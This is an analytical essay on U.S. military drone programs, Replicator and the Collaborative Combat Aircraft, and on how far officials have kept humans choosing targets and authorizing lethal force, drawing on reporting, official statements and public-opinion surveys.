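A guided FPV drone in Ukraine usually has its own pilot, who picks the target. Robert Work had hoped that one mission commander could direct a whole swarm. In August 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, an effort to buy enough drones for that to matter. Replicator tests the doctrine's limit on direction, which requires people to give the machines their task, area and rules and to decide on tactics.

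### Thousands of drones in two years

Kathleen Hicks, who then held Work's old post of deputy secretary, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 and gave more details nine days later. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), the department would field "attritable" autonomous systems, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. It would field them "at a scale of multiple thousands", in several domains such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. That put the deadline in August 2025.

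Hicks wanted the drones to make up for China's greater number of ships, missiles and troops. Work had looked for an advantage in something other than numbers, but Hicks promised to counter the mass of China's People's Liberation Army "with mass of our own" (The Washington Times, 2025).

Hicks also wanted to prove that the Pentagon could buy new technology quickly. In their history *Move Fast and Scale*, she and her former speechwriter recall watching the armed services neglect uncrewed aircraft for years (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). One of their examples is UCLASS, the armed carrier drone that Work turned into a tanker. They write that people generally blamed cultural resistance for that decision, though they concede that it may have been the wisest one. They don't mention human control over weapons in their account of the decision.

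Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. The services ran most of the purchases, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, coordinated the work.

### The drones and the software

The Pentagon kept much of Replicator's purchase list secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), officials confirmed the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that Ukraine was already using, and two small Army reconnaissance drones, the Ghost-X and the C-100. They also confirmed uncrewed boats and Anduril's Altius-600. Replicator therefore bought at least one machine that can do more by itself than its maker says it will do.

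The second batch, which Hicks approved in the summer of 2024, emphasized software more. It was supposed to let different kinds of drones, in the air and at sea, communicate and cooperate while an enemy tried to stop them. The Pentagon picked seven companies to work on autonomy and on command and control. Aditi Kumar, the Defense Innovation Unit's former second-in-command, explained the need for such software in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a panel transcript, saying that thousands of pieces of hardware were "not that helpful" to a commander trying to orchestrate them all.

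An official quoted by the Congressional Research Service said the software should help drones "respond to a very dynamic environment". To do that, it has to make some tactical choices, such as which drone attacks first and from which side. In the missile salvo Work described in 2015, the machine only suggested new tactics and the commander decided. Someone who sends a swarm against a flotilla and leaves the details to software still sets the task, the area and the rules. But Work had also promised the Army that people would decide on tactics, and this kind of software would leave them fewer tactical decisions to make.

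### What officials said about human control

According to ExecutiveGov (2023), Hicks said at the launch that developers would follow the department's ethical and responsible approach to AI and autonomy. In London in December 2024, she called Replicator "a pathfinder" for "responsible autonomy", according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Neither phrase specifies what an operator must do.

In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press that officials also insisted humans would always be in control. The experts he consulted thought faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles, especially with swarms.

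T.S. Allen, who directed the drone half of Replicator until mid-2025, said more specifically at Brookings that commanders would still exercise "appropriate human judgment over the use of force", the directive's wording. He expected machines to take over more of the process of destroying a tank, which he thought would make the decision to send a weapon after one more important. His position is close to Work's 2021 principles and less strict than a promise that a person will approve each shot.

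### Two hundred drones and one operator

Suppose 200 drones reach a battle at the same moment and each finds a target. One operator needs 30 seconds to look at each picture and approve the shot, so approving all 200 takes 100 minutes. If the drones' batteries let them circle for only 40 minutes, the operator gets through 80 of them and the other 120 come down unused. At ten seconds per picture, approving all 200 still takes about 33 minutes, and the operator is more likely to fail to notice an ambulance.

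The queue forms only because the drones arrive together. If the same 200 attacks were spread over two hours, one operator could handle them. Ukraine, with far more drones, could still give most flights a pilot because the drones don't all fly at once. Buying huge numbers of drones therefore doesn't force a military to give up human approval, but attacking with hundreds at the same time might.

There are several ways to shorten the queue, and they affect the doctrine's limits differently.

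| Method | Time for approvals | Does a human choose the targets? | Does a human direct the machines? | Does a human authorize lethal force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator approves each drone's shot | 100 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each shot |
| Twenty operators share the work | 5 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each shot |
| One operator approves 20 ships | 10 minutes | Yes | Yes, but software assigns the drones | Yes, for each ship |
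| One operator approves four tank formations | 2 minutes | Yes, as groups | Yes, but software divides up the attack | Yes, for each formation |
| One operator approves an area | 30 seconds | No, only a type and an area | Yes, in advance | Only for the attack as a whole |
| The drones attack unless the operator stops them | None | No | In advance, and by stopping them | Only in advance |

Adding operators keeps every limit in place, but each operator needs training and a working radio link. The Congressional Research Service lists the number of people needed to operate thousands of drones among the open questions for Congress.

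Approving each target takes less time than approving each drone. If the 200 drones face 20 ships, a person can approve the ships one by one and let software send ten drones to each. Approving a whole formation of tanks at once is quicker still, but if the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it becomes doubtful that a person chose the targets.

When an operator approves an area, software picks the individual targets in it, so the weapon counts as autonomous and normally needs senior review. The same is true of drones that attack unless someone stops them. If the 200 attacks take five minutes, the operator has a second and a half to judge each one. That may be enough to halt the whole swarm when something has obviously gone wrong, but it is hardly enough to catch a single mistaken target.

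Human direction is the hardest limit to remove. Even with full delegation, a person launched the swarm and told it where to go. The faster methods mostly remove human choice of targets and approval of individual shots. Officials' public remarks about Replicator are vague enough to be consistent with every row of the table.

### Hundreds by the deadline

Allen told the Brookings audience on 21 August 2025 that Replicator had delivered "hundreds of drones" by the time he left, around June, with "thousands more on contract" and still being produced. He counted this as a success, but it was well short of the goal of fielding multiple thousands by August.

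The Congressional Research Service also reports that only hundreds had arrived, but it attributes this to one former defense official and links to the Brookings event, so it is probably repeating Allen. However, DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* cites several current and former officials who suggested hundreds, and The Washington Times reached the same conclusion after interviewing a dozen people. The Pentagon has kept the exact number secret.

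The Belfer Center's September 2025 study *Is Replicator Replicable?* repeats a more favorable report from the Defense Innovation Unit, which said it was on track to deliver the planned quantity. Hicks and Sherman also maintain that Replicator was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025. They say they don't know what happened after that, but think the department may have reached the goal.

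### Why it fell short

The Wall Street Journal investigated the delays in September 2025. Several of the chosen drones had repeatedly failed in testing, according to DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025), which summarized the investigation. Responsible Statecraft quotes the Journal as also finding that some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make for the Pentagon to buy enough of them. Some had been "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them.

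The Congressional Research Service is more cautious. It lists technical, schedule and cost risks without stating which caused the shortfall. It does cite Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst who told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's purchasing system couldn't meet Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances.

People who had worked on Replicator gave other explanations. Some told The Washington Times about turf wars between the Defense Innovation Unit and the services, and one former official said that the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" at first. Hicks and Sherman stress that Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. They also mention that wind and wildfires in California interrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade.

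The team chose unfinished systems partly on purpose. Kumar said that it bought some drones that were ready to scale up and others that it knew might not be ready in two years. When Hicks announced the goal, Kumar said, everyone thought about hardware, but "the real challenge ended up being on the software side". Allen's team spent about six months just gathering the department's scattered test and field data in places where developers could use it. Kumar also said that complexity jumps once more than about 30 machines have to work together, and that the department had not yet mastered that step.

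The missing software affects human control as well as speed. In the example with 200 drones, only the first two methods work without software that coordinates the group. Until that software exists, a commander who wants to use many drones together needs many operators, so people keep close control whether or not doctrine requires it.

### Did rules on human control cause any of the delay?

None of these accounts names such rules as a cause. That omission is some evidence that they weren't one, because the people who ran Replicator complained freely about Congress, the budget process and the services. Hicks and Sherman mention "policy" barriers in general terms but don't identify the directive as one. The Congressional Research Service mentions the directive only as something Congress may want to check Replicator against. Hicks may have been reluctant to criticize the directive, since the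 department had reissued it while she was deputy secretary. But the reporters who interviewed less loyal sources didn't hear about it either.

The closest thing to an exception is a remark Kumar made at the end of the Brookings event. The moderator had asked whether several imagined systems, including a mesh of drones over Seoul that shoots down North Korean artillery shells, would be possible within five to ten years. Kumar thought the technology was feasible and expected the obstacles to be organizational and human. She listed prototyping, testing and fielding, then working through "the autonomy policy directive" and deciding how people team with the machines and where human judgment is appropriate. She called figuring that out "probably the longest pole in the tent", meaning the part likely to take longest. She was talking about future weapons and named the directive alongside ordinary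 testing, but this former leader of Replicator evidently expected questions of human control to delay systems more autonomous than the ones she had bought.

The directive could also have affected which drones the Pentagon considered, before any purchase. A two-year deadline favors drones that don't need a senior review, since the review has no time limit. Michael Horowitz, whose office received the requests for review, was also one of the advisers Hicks relied on to judge whether enough systems could be ready. He would have known which candidates were likely to need approval. If he or anyone else set a weapon aside for that reason, the directive would have shortened the list of candidates without causing a delay that anyone could report. This is speculation, and nobody involved has described such a case.

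### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

When the two years were up, the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando forces. It told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire portfolio had moved, under Marine Lieutenant General Francis Donovan. By then Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had assigned the counter-drone half, Replicator 2, to Joint Interagency Task Force 401.

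The group inherited the unfinished software for commanding drones together. Kumar had said in August 2025 that the department was testing it in increasingly complex forms and "blowing up some boats." She had also pointed out that because each service buys its own drones, nobody had settled who would own and maintain the software they all share, a question that a single group could at least answer. According to Hicks and Sherman, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in December 2025 that his forces were holding live exercises with Replicator in secure places and had made even more progress in recent months.

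Congress's budget act of July 2025 had already included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that the whole act put $4 billion to $8 billion into the kinds of drones and software Replicator had bought. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million and more than 50 times Replicator's planned two-year cost. The request shows the scale of the department's ambitions, but it doesn't determine how many drones each operator would direct.

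In a statement quoted by The Washington Times, the Pentagon said the transfer was meant to rapidly procure and field drones for specific missions. The quoted statement didn't mention what operators would decide.

David Berger, a retired commandant of the Marine Corps, was franker about where this might lead. At Brookings he called teaming between crewed and uncrewed machines, Work's central idea, "a step towards something else", namely teams made up of robotic systems. He imagined groups of them operating with no human pilot to accompany, and he asked where the person would fit in. He expected the machines to keep working together when communication with them was difficult. Berger had left the Marines before Replicator began, so he wasn't describing its plans.

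### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth went further on 30 September 2026, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of an armed service, and would speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the military. Because such a command needs legislation, Hegseth set up a temporary team, Project Agincourt, to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, took leave to run the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

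According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a one-page memo of 30 November gave the team until the end of December to consult Congress about the command's powers and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander. If Congress didn't pass a law, Hegseth could delegate powers he already had, according to the memo.

In the memo, the leaders of Project Agincourt describe the command's mission as bringing the military and industry together to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange". Winning that exchange means making the enemy spend more on defense than the drones cost. The mission statement gives people no particular role in choosing targets or approving attacks. That omission shouldn't be given much weight, since a mission statement wouldn't normally contain rules of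 engagement and the directive applies to the new command's weapons anyway. But neither the memo nor Hegseth's speech, as Vincent reported them, contains even a general assurance like the one Hicks gave when she launched Replicator.

Both do mention people as a workforce. Hegseth announced new military job categories and career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters", and under the memo, Project Agincourt must direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026. More trained operators would make it easier to have a person approve each shot, even in a large attack. But the same job titles could also cover operators trained to supervise swarms that choose their own targets.

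## Authorizing the shot: Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly and fight beside crewed fighters. The Air Force has been more specific about human control over them than officials were about Replicator. It announced the first missile launch in July 2026, in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, and promised that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator would decide to release one. That limit on authorization is at least as strict as Robert Work's March 2016 pledge, since Work made an exception for attacks too fast for human reactions and the Air Force's statement has none.

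The promise covers a large program. In 2023 an Air Force official described a notional fleet of 1,000 jets, two for each of about 500 advanced fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, estimated that each would cost $25 million to $30 million. The Air Force first planned to order just over 100 of the initial version, Increment 1. It now wants at least 500 by 2032, according to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026).

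CCA is also the clearest descendant of Work's idea of using crewed and uncrewed machines on the same mission. General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said in December 2023 that the future would be "about human-machine teaming" and that CCA would get the service there, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. Six research projects prepared the way for CCA, including DARPA's CODE, which worked on software that would let one operator supervise several uncrewed aircraft.

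### Who does what

Each jet runs two kinds of software. Flight software handles takeoff, landing and following a route. Mission software takes a short order from a person and decides how to carry it out, as explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). Shield AI, one of the suppliers, says its program can steer around no-fly zones, react to unexpected conditions and complete a mission without human intervention.

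The Air Force has given the mission software a fairly narrow initial job. It will use air-to-air weapons, take tasks from pilots in other aircraft and send them sensor data, according to FlightGlobal (2026). A person gives the jet its task and authorizes its use of weapons but doesn't steer it.

Mission software has to follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that more than 30 companies helped develop. It defines how the software connects to the rest of the aircraft, so one company's program can run on another company's jet. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the service's fighter purchases, said the Air Force could put the best algorithms on any compliant aircraft, whichever company wrote them.

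Certifying that aircraft software is safe to fly has long been so slow that builders tend to freeze it afterwards. According to CSIS, the A-GRA standard also lets the government certify some parts, leave them largely unchanged and replace separate modules around them.

### From first flight to first missile

General Atomics flew its prototype, the YFQ-42A, on 27 August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. Both jets began flying with mission software in February 2026, the YFQ-42A with Sidekick, by the RTX subsidiary Collins Aerospace, on 12 February and the YFQ-44A with Shield AI's Hivemind on 24 February. Sidekick controlled its jet for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent commands. That month the Air Force confirmed that Anduril's jet was carrying inert missiles.

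A YFQ-42A crashed in early April because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Flights of that model stopped for six weeks. In May, General Atomics tested the link between pilot and drone using one of its older drones, the MQ-20 Avenger. A pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to send tactical commands to the Avenger in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*.

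The Air Force ordered production versions of both jets on 16 June. The same day, it gave Anduril, Collins and Shield AI mission software contracts that funded the first of two six-month rounds of competition, according to Seck's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (2026). It had therefore chosen the aircraft before finishing the competition for the software that would carry out their attacks. For fiscal 2027 it requested $1.37 billion for development, $996.5 million for purchases and $150 million toward the following year's purchases, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*.

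In July a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In September General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E, but teaming trials were still to come, according to Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*. In November the YFQ-42A also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, becoming the first CCA to launch a missile from an internal weapons bay, according to D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*.

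Turkey and Australia had already fired missiles from similar drones at real target aircraft in December 2025. Neither American launch required an operator to decide whether a real aircraft was hostile.

### What the operator approves

In Anduril's account of the July launch, the jet took off and the company's Lattice software received a target track, a running record of an object's position and course. An operator then ordered the jet to engage that target, and it fired "as instructed", according to Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. By that account, a person chose a specific target and authorized the attack, which satisfies the strict versions of both limits.

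General Dale White, who oversees the program, described the test more loosely in the Air Force's announcement, saying that CCA could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This matches Anduril's description if the pilot has approved a track and the parameters only govern how the jet approaches and when it fires. But "parameters" could also mean an area of sky and a type of aircraft. A jet with those instructions would choose its own targets and would count as an autonomous weapon under the directive.

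The narrower reading is more likely, because White's remark came a paragraph or two after the promise that CCA would not use weapons autonomously, and the same announcement calls the jets semi-autonomous. But the Air Force hasn't defined how specific an order to shoot has to be.

An AIM-120 switches on its own radar for the last part of its flight and homes in by itself. It does the same when a pilot fires it from an F-35, so this is hardly evidence against the limit. But it does mean the Air Force's promise covers the release of the missile rather than what it eventually hits.

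Even so, the Air Force's promise goes well beyond the directive. The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop.

### When the link fails

A rule that a person must authorize each shot limits a jet most when it can't reach that person. In its essay on software and autonomy, CSIS called the link to an operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. The Air Force plans to use CCA in the most dangerous part of a war with a country like China, where jamming would probably be heavy. If the Air Force applies the rule strictly, a jet that loses contact before a person authorizes a shot can't fire its missiles, however good its software is.

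Officials don't appear to have explained in public what the jet would do if it lost its link to the operator. In the July announcement, the Air Force didn't mention that possibility and promised that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", which nobody can guarantee against a capable jammer. The jet might fly home, keep acting as a decoy, or finish an attack that a person had already ordered.

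Finishing an attack is the hard case. Suppose a pilot orders a shot at an enemy bomber, the jet needs three minutes to get into position, and the link fails after one. If the jet fires anyway, a person authorized the shot, but on information that is by then two minutes old, and the pilot can no longer cancel it. If it holds fire, the bomber may escape. Either design would keep the Air Force's promise about who decides to release a weapon. If the link fails before the pilot has approved a target, only holding fire would keep it. A jet that then chose a bomber by itself would work like the imaginary tank-hunting drone that attacks without approval once its link drops.

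A requirement to hold fire would be strong evidence of constraint, because the Air Force would be giving up shots that its software could take. The tests it has described are weaker evidence, because any drone that fires on command has to pass such tests, including one that can also fire without a command. Before the launches, the Air Force checked the data link between the aircraft and the missile and made sure the jet carried out operators' commands precisely.

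### A limit in replaceable software

CSIS concluded in 2024 that CCA might not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon as long as people alone decided what to attack, but that this could change. Letting the jets select and engage targets could take "a relatively minor software update", but getting permission would be much harder because the directive would then require a senior review. The government had not said whether CCA would go through one.

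Kendall made a similar point in a 2026 book, *Lethal Autonomy*. An excerpt, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (Kendall, 2026), describes human control as a trigger. In a modern weapon the trigger is usually a digital switch, often far from the weapon, and a person's decision reaches the weapon over a data link. To remove the person, an engineer only has to let the software close the switch. Kendall called the boundary between human control and autonomy "technically trivial" and thought a country could easily hide crossing it. Stressing how easy cheating would be helped his argument that a treaty against autonomous weapons would be unenforceable. But he had run the Air Force while it developed CCA, and his description of the switch isn't controversial.

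Where engineers put the requirement for operator approval therefore matters. A-GRA would let them put it in the certified part of the software, which rarely changes. New mission software from any company then couldn't fire without an operator's command, and removing the requirement would mean recertifying that part. Engineers could also put it in the mission software, where the next supplier's version might handle it differently. When Air Force officials announced the A-GRA tests, they talked about competition and speed and didn't mention weapons approval, so outsiders can't tell which option the engineers chose.

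The modular design could also make the limit easier to lift. CSIS suggested that senior review, like certification, would benefit from treating bounded pieces of software separately. Officials might then be able to examine a new targeting module without reopening the approval of everything else. If they accepted it, the Air Force could install it on hundreds of jets it already owned.

Although the policy can be removed, while it lasts the Air Force has to provide enough operators and communication links, and pilots have to plan for losing contact. But these requirements mostly limit how the Air Force uses the jets. The hardware it has bought, including sensors, missiles and computers, could probably work in a more autonomous version too.

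### Kendall's warning

Kendall himself thought requiring human approval could lose a war. In December 2023 he spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum, where Work had presented the centaur idea eight years earlier. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said. He thought people could supervise the AI, but an air force whose operators tried to intervene would be too slow. Taken literally, his statement implies that a jet that needs human approval to fire would lose.

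Seven months later, Kendall said the Air Force had a policy of "meaningful human control of the application of force" and would keep it, according to Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who’s to blame?* (2024). He added that the policy left "a lot of gray space". It didn't settle how sure an operator must be that something is a threat, or how much risk to civilians is acceptable. He also worried that opponents would field weapons without such restraint.

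The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because "meaningful human control" could include a human watching an AI that fires by itself. If so, the July 2026 promise is stricter than anything Kendall said in 2024.

Kendall returned to the subject the day after the Air Force announced the first missile launch, at a discussion that the Mitchell Institute's *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026) advertised for 16 July. He had been out of office for a year and a half. Once AI is better than people at deciding whom to kill, he said, "let the AI do it" (Air Force Times, *‘Let the AI do it’*). He insisted that the military would first have to test the AI enough to be confident of this. He also recalled flying in an F-16 that AI controlled in a mock fight against an experienced pilot, and he thought the AI was at least as good as the best pilots.

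That mock fight was a close-range turning fight, where a human delay of a second or two could be fatal. CCA's first missile is designed for much longer distances, where pilots will often have time to look at a track and approve a shot. Kendall's warning therefore applies less to the program's first mission than to later ones, such as dogfighting or defending a fighter from a sudden attack.

Still, the secretary's record is some evidence of constraint. He expected the human to be a handicap but said the policy would stay, so he presumably had reasons besides winning air battles. He may also have thought the human would become a handicap only later, once the software met his standard for trust. He didn't attribute the policy to Work or to the centaur doctrine.

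### Why a person still approves the shot

The Air Force may be keeping the operator because the software isn't ready. The April crash gave testers good reason for caution, although it came from an autopilot error and isn't evidence of how well the mission software recognizes targets. In February, a Collins manager told FlightGlobal that Sidekick's developers were concentrating on "aviating and navigating" and moving quickly toward tactical uses. Both launches were aimed at digital targets, so there is no public evidence that the software can reliably distinguish a bomber from an airliner. The doctrine would be a better explanation if the Air Force kept the operator after the software had passed a test of that ability.

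Approving each shot also takes little time when a pilot controls only a few drones. In the earlier example, one operator needed 100 minutes to approve the shots of 200 drones. Anduril's prototype carries weapons at two points, one under each wing. If each point holds one missile, a fighter pilot with two CCAs has four shots to approve, which takes two minutes at 30 seconds each. The pilot might be evading missiles at the time, but few approvals would be waiting. Promising human approval of every shot would have limited a swarm program much more.

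Pilots have an interest in the rule. CSIS said the Air Force's pilot-centered leadership had been slow to adopt remotely flown drones. In an article for the Air Force's university, Brown described an unresolved struggle within the service over how large a role autonomy should have. The service paused its next crewed fighter in July 2024, partly because of advances in autonomous aircraft, and revived it in March 2025. That year it told Congress that CCA would enhance crewed aircraft, not replace them. A service run by pilots might well give the pilot the final say regardless of what Work had promised. But the Air Force's promise mentions only a "human operator", who could be on the ground, so protecting the pilot's job can't be the whole explanation.

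Pilots have already begun to direct the aircraft less closely as they come to trust them. Helfrich said that the first pilots to work with CCA wanted all the information and wanted to control "every minute thing" it did. As they grew more comfortable, they began to say, "Nah, I don't need to see that." He wasn't talking about permission to fire, but if the weapons rule rests on the same unease, the Air Force's own pilots will probably press it to relax the rule.

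The Air Force also has a simpler administrative motive for leaving the choice of target to an operator. CCA then does not need the senior review, and the Air Force wants the jets in service before 2030.

Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* provides the best evidence that a rule about human control changed a design. It covered a panel of officials, one of whom, Borger, explained that software can identify threats and recommend attacks, but operators still confirm that a target is hostile and authorize the weapon. Another panelist, McMullen, said his test teams had applied this principle in flight experiments by making autonomous software request permission before acting. This changed how the software behaved, unlike the paragraph the Army added to its ATLAS notice.

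They had in mind Directive 3000.09, which, in the magazine's paraphrase, requires humans to stay in control of lethal decisions. The directive does not require that. If the magazine paraphrased them accurately, people working on CCA designed their experiments around a stricter rule than the written one, just as other officials had mistaken the directive for a ban.

The stricter rule is the one Work and Ashton Carter had promised in public. As defense secretary, Carter said he was certain "our public will insist on a human being involved" when the military uses force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need for a Human in the Loop*, and Air Force leaders agreed. Later, officials planning the service's drone fleet expected people to stay heavily in the loop for certain sensitive decisions "for the foreseeable future", according to TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future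 Drones Air Force Generals Say*. When the Air Force announced the July launch, it called human oversight "a foundational principle" of the program but cited neither Carter nor the doctrine. The 2026 promise may plausibly still have come from Carter's, with officials repeating it to one another for a decade.

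## Whether the language of teaming eased public, company and allied concern

The Air Force's July 2026 promise about CCA set a rule for the jets and gave outsiders a reason to accept them. The centaur doctrine may have worked mainly by giving outsiders a reason to accept military autonomy. Showing this would require evidence that officials meant to ease people's concern, and separate evidence that those people became less concerned.

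### Chess in London

On 10 September 2015, Robert Work told an audience at the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank in London, that the Third Offset would be based on human-machine collaboration. According to Defense News, he anticipated that people would say "oh my gosh, you're going to have killer robots". He answered with his chess example, in which pairs of people and computers routinely beat either alone, and said the Pentagon wanted "human-centered autonomy".

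This is good evidence that he meant to reassure. But in Defense News' account, he answered a moral worry with a claim about performance and didn't promise that a machine would never decide to kill. Reassurance also wasn't the main purpose of the speech. Cronk's *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting* (2015), published by the Pentagon's news service, opened with the need to strengthen a weakened deterrent.

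Eight months earlier, in January 2015, Work had presented the strategy to allies at a Washington conference on NATO's future. The transcript, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work, 2015), contains no pledge about human control. He mentioned robotics and autonomous guidance only briefly, among technologies that private companies were developing. He addressed allies' fear that American technology would leave their forces behind, and linked that fear to their shrinking defense budgets. He may not have needed a pledge about human control until learning machines became central to the plan.

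In September 2016, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's paraphrase, he told an Air Force conference that the Pentagon wasn't trying to build "Skynet", the machine intelligence of the *Terminator* movies. He said the aim was to enhance and speed up human control of forces. The denial committed him to very little, because it didn't rule out a drone that searches a marked area for any tank.

American diplomats were more careful that year. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a deliberately vague standard, because the right level depends on where a weapon operates. Governments at the UN were discussing possible rules for such weapons, so a carelessly worded promise there could later have caused problems for the Pentagon. Work made his categorical pledge of March 2016 to a newspaper's audience in Washington. The contrast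 is consistent with officials stating the doctrine most strictly where they were least bound by it, though Work also spoke loosely on other occasions when he had nothing to gain from it.

### Does a human operator win people over?

Before the doctrine appeared, a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Opposition was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*.

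Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 79 percent wanted a person to have the final say on any use of lethal force, including 81 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans. In an advocacy group's poll, reported in Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, 75 percent wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions about lethal force.

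The questions differ too much from Carpenter's to show a trend. People who want human control may also be either relaxed because they trust that a human decides, or worried because they don't. The ITIF poll suggests worry, since majorities were "very concerned" about every use of AI it asked about. But Morning Consult conducted the poll during a highly publicized fight between the Pentagon and an AI company, which may have raised the numbers.

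Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, compared uses of military AI more systematically. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and five members of the European Union. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six uses on a seven-point scale, from analyzing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They rated the last use least appropriate in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

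That item described a defensive system. Work's doctrine made an exception for defense against very fast attacks, so he had never promised to avoid part of what the public liked least. The match is imperfect because the item described enemy units on a battlefield, with no mention of an attack too fast for people to handle.

Moral objections to machines that kill had almost no association with people's views of military AI as a whole (-0.02 in a standardized model, where 0 means no association). The association was stronger for the fully autonomous weapon alone, at -0.17. Belief that AI benefits society had a much stronger association with views of that weapon, at 0.74. If these associations reflect causes, a pledge about human control would ease concern about a narrow class of weapons, while views of other military AI would depend largely on the public's general opinion of AI.

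The six items also differed in more than human oversight, so Jungherr and colleagues can't isolate the effect of adding an operator. *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023), an experiment on 999 American adults in June 2022, comes closer. It asked them to imagine a UN-backed force in Nigeria that has located a suspected insurgent camp in a village. The commander can send a drone whose human pilot picks the target or one whose software does. Everybody had to choose between the two, but the researchers varied what they said about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

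Only 7 percent of people given no information on risk chose the autonomous drone. For the other groups, the researchers reported changes in the odds of choosing it (the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't). The last column converts those changes into approximate percentages.

| What respondents learned about mistakes | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone | Approximate share choosing it |
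|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Starting point | 7 percent |
| Both drones carry the same risk | 2.0 times the odds in the row above | 13 percent |
| The piloted drone is modestly riskier | 10.2 times the odds in the row above | 61 percent |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | 1.2 times the odds in the row above, within chance variation | 66 percent |

People start with a strong preference for a human pilot, but a majority give it up for a modest gain in accuracy. Part of the initial preference comes from a belief that machines make more mistakes. In a separate sample of 300, people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 percent of the time and the piloted one about 37 percent. But those who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the pilot.

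Another group was told that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths. This didn't significantly raise support for the autonomous drone. In another survey, most of the 1,037 respondents thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for an autonomous drone's mistakes, but that belief didn't predict which drone they preferred. After he left office, Work relied heavily on the commander's responsibility for whatever a weapon does. If the experiment is right, stressing that responsibility is a poor way to reassure the public.

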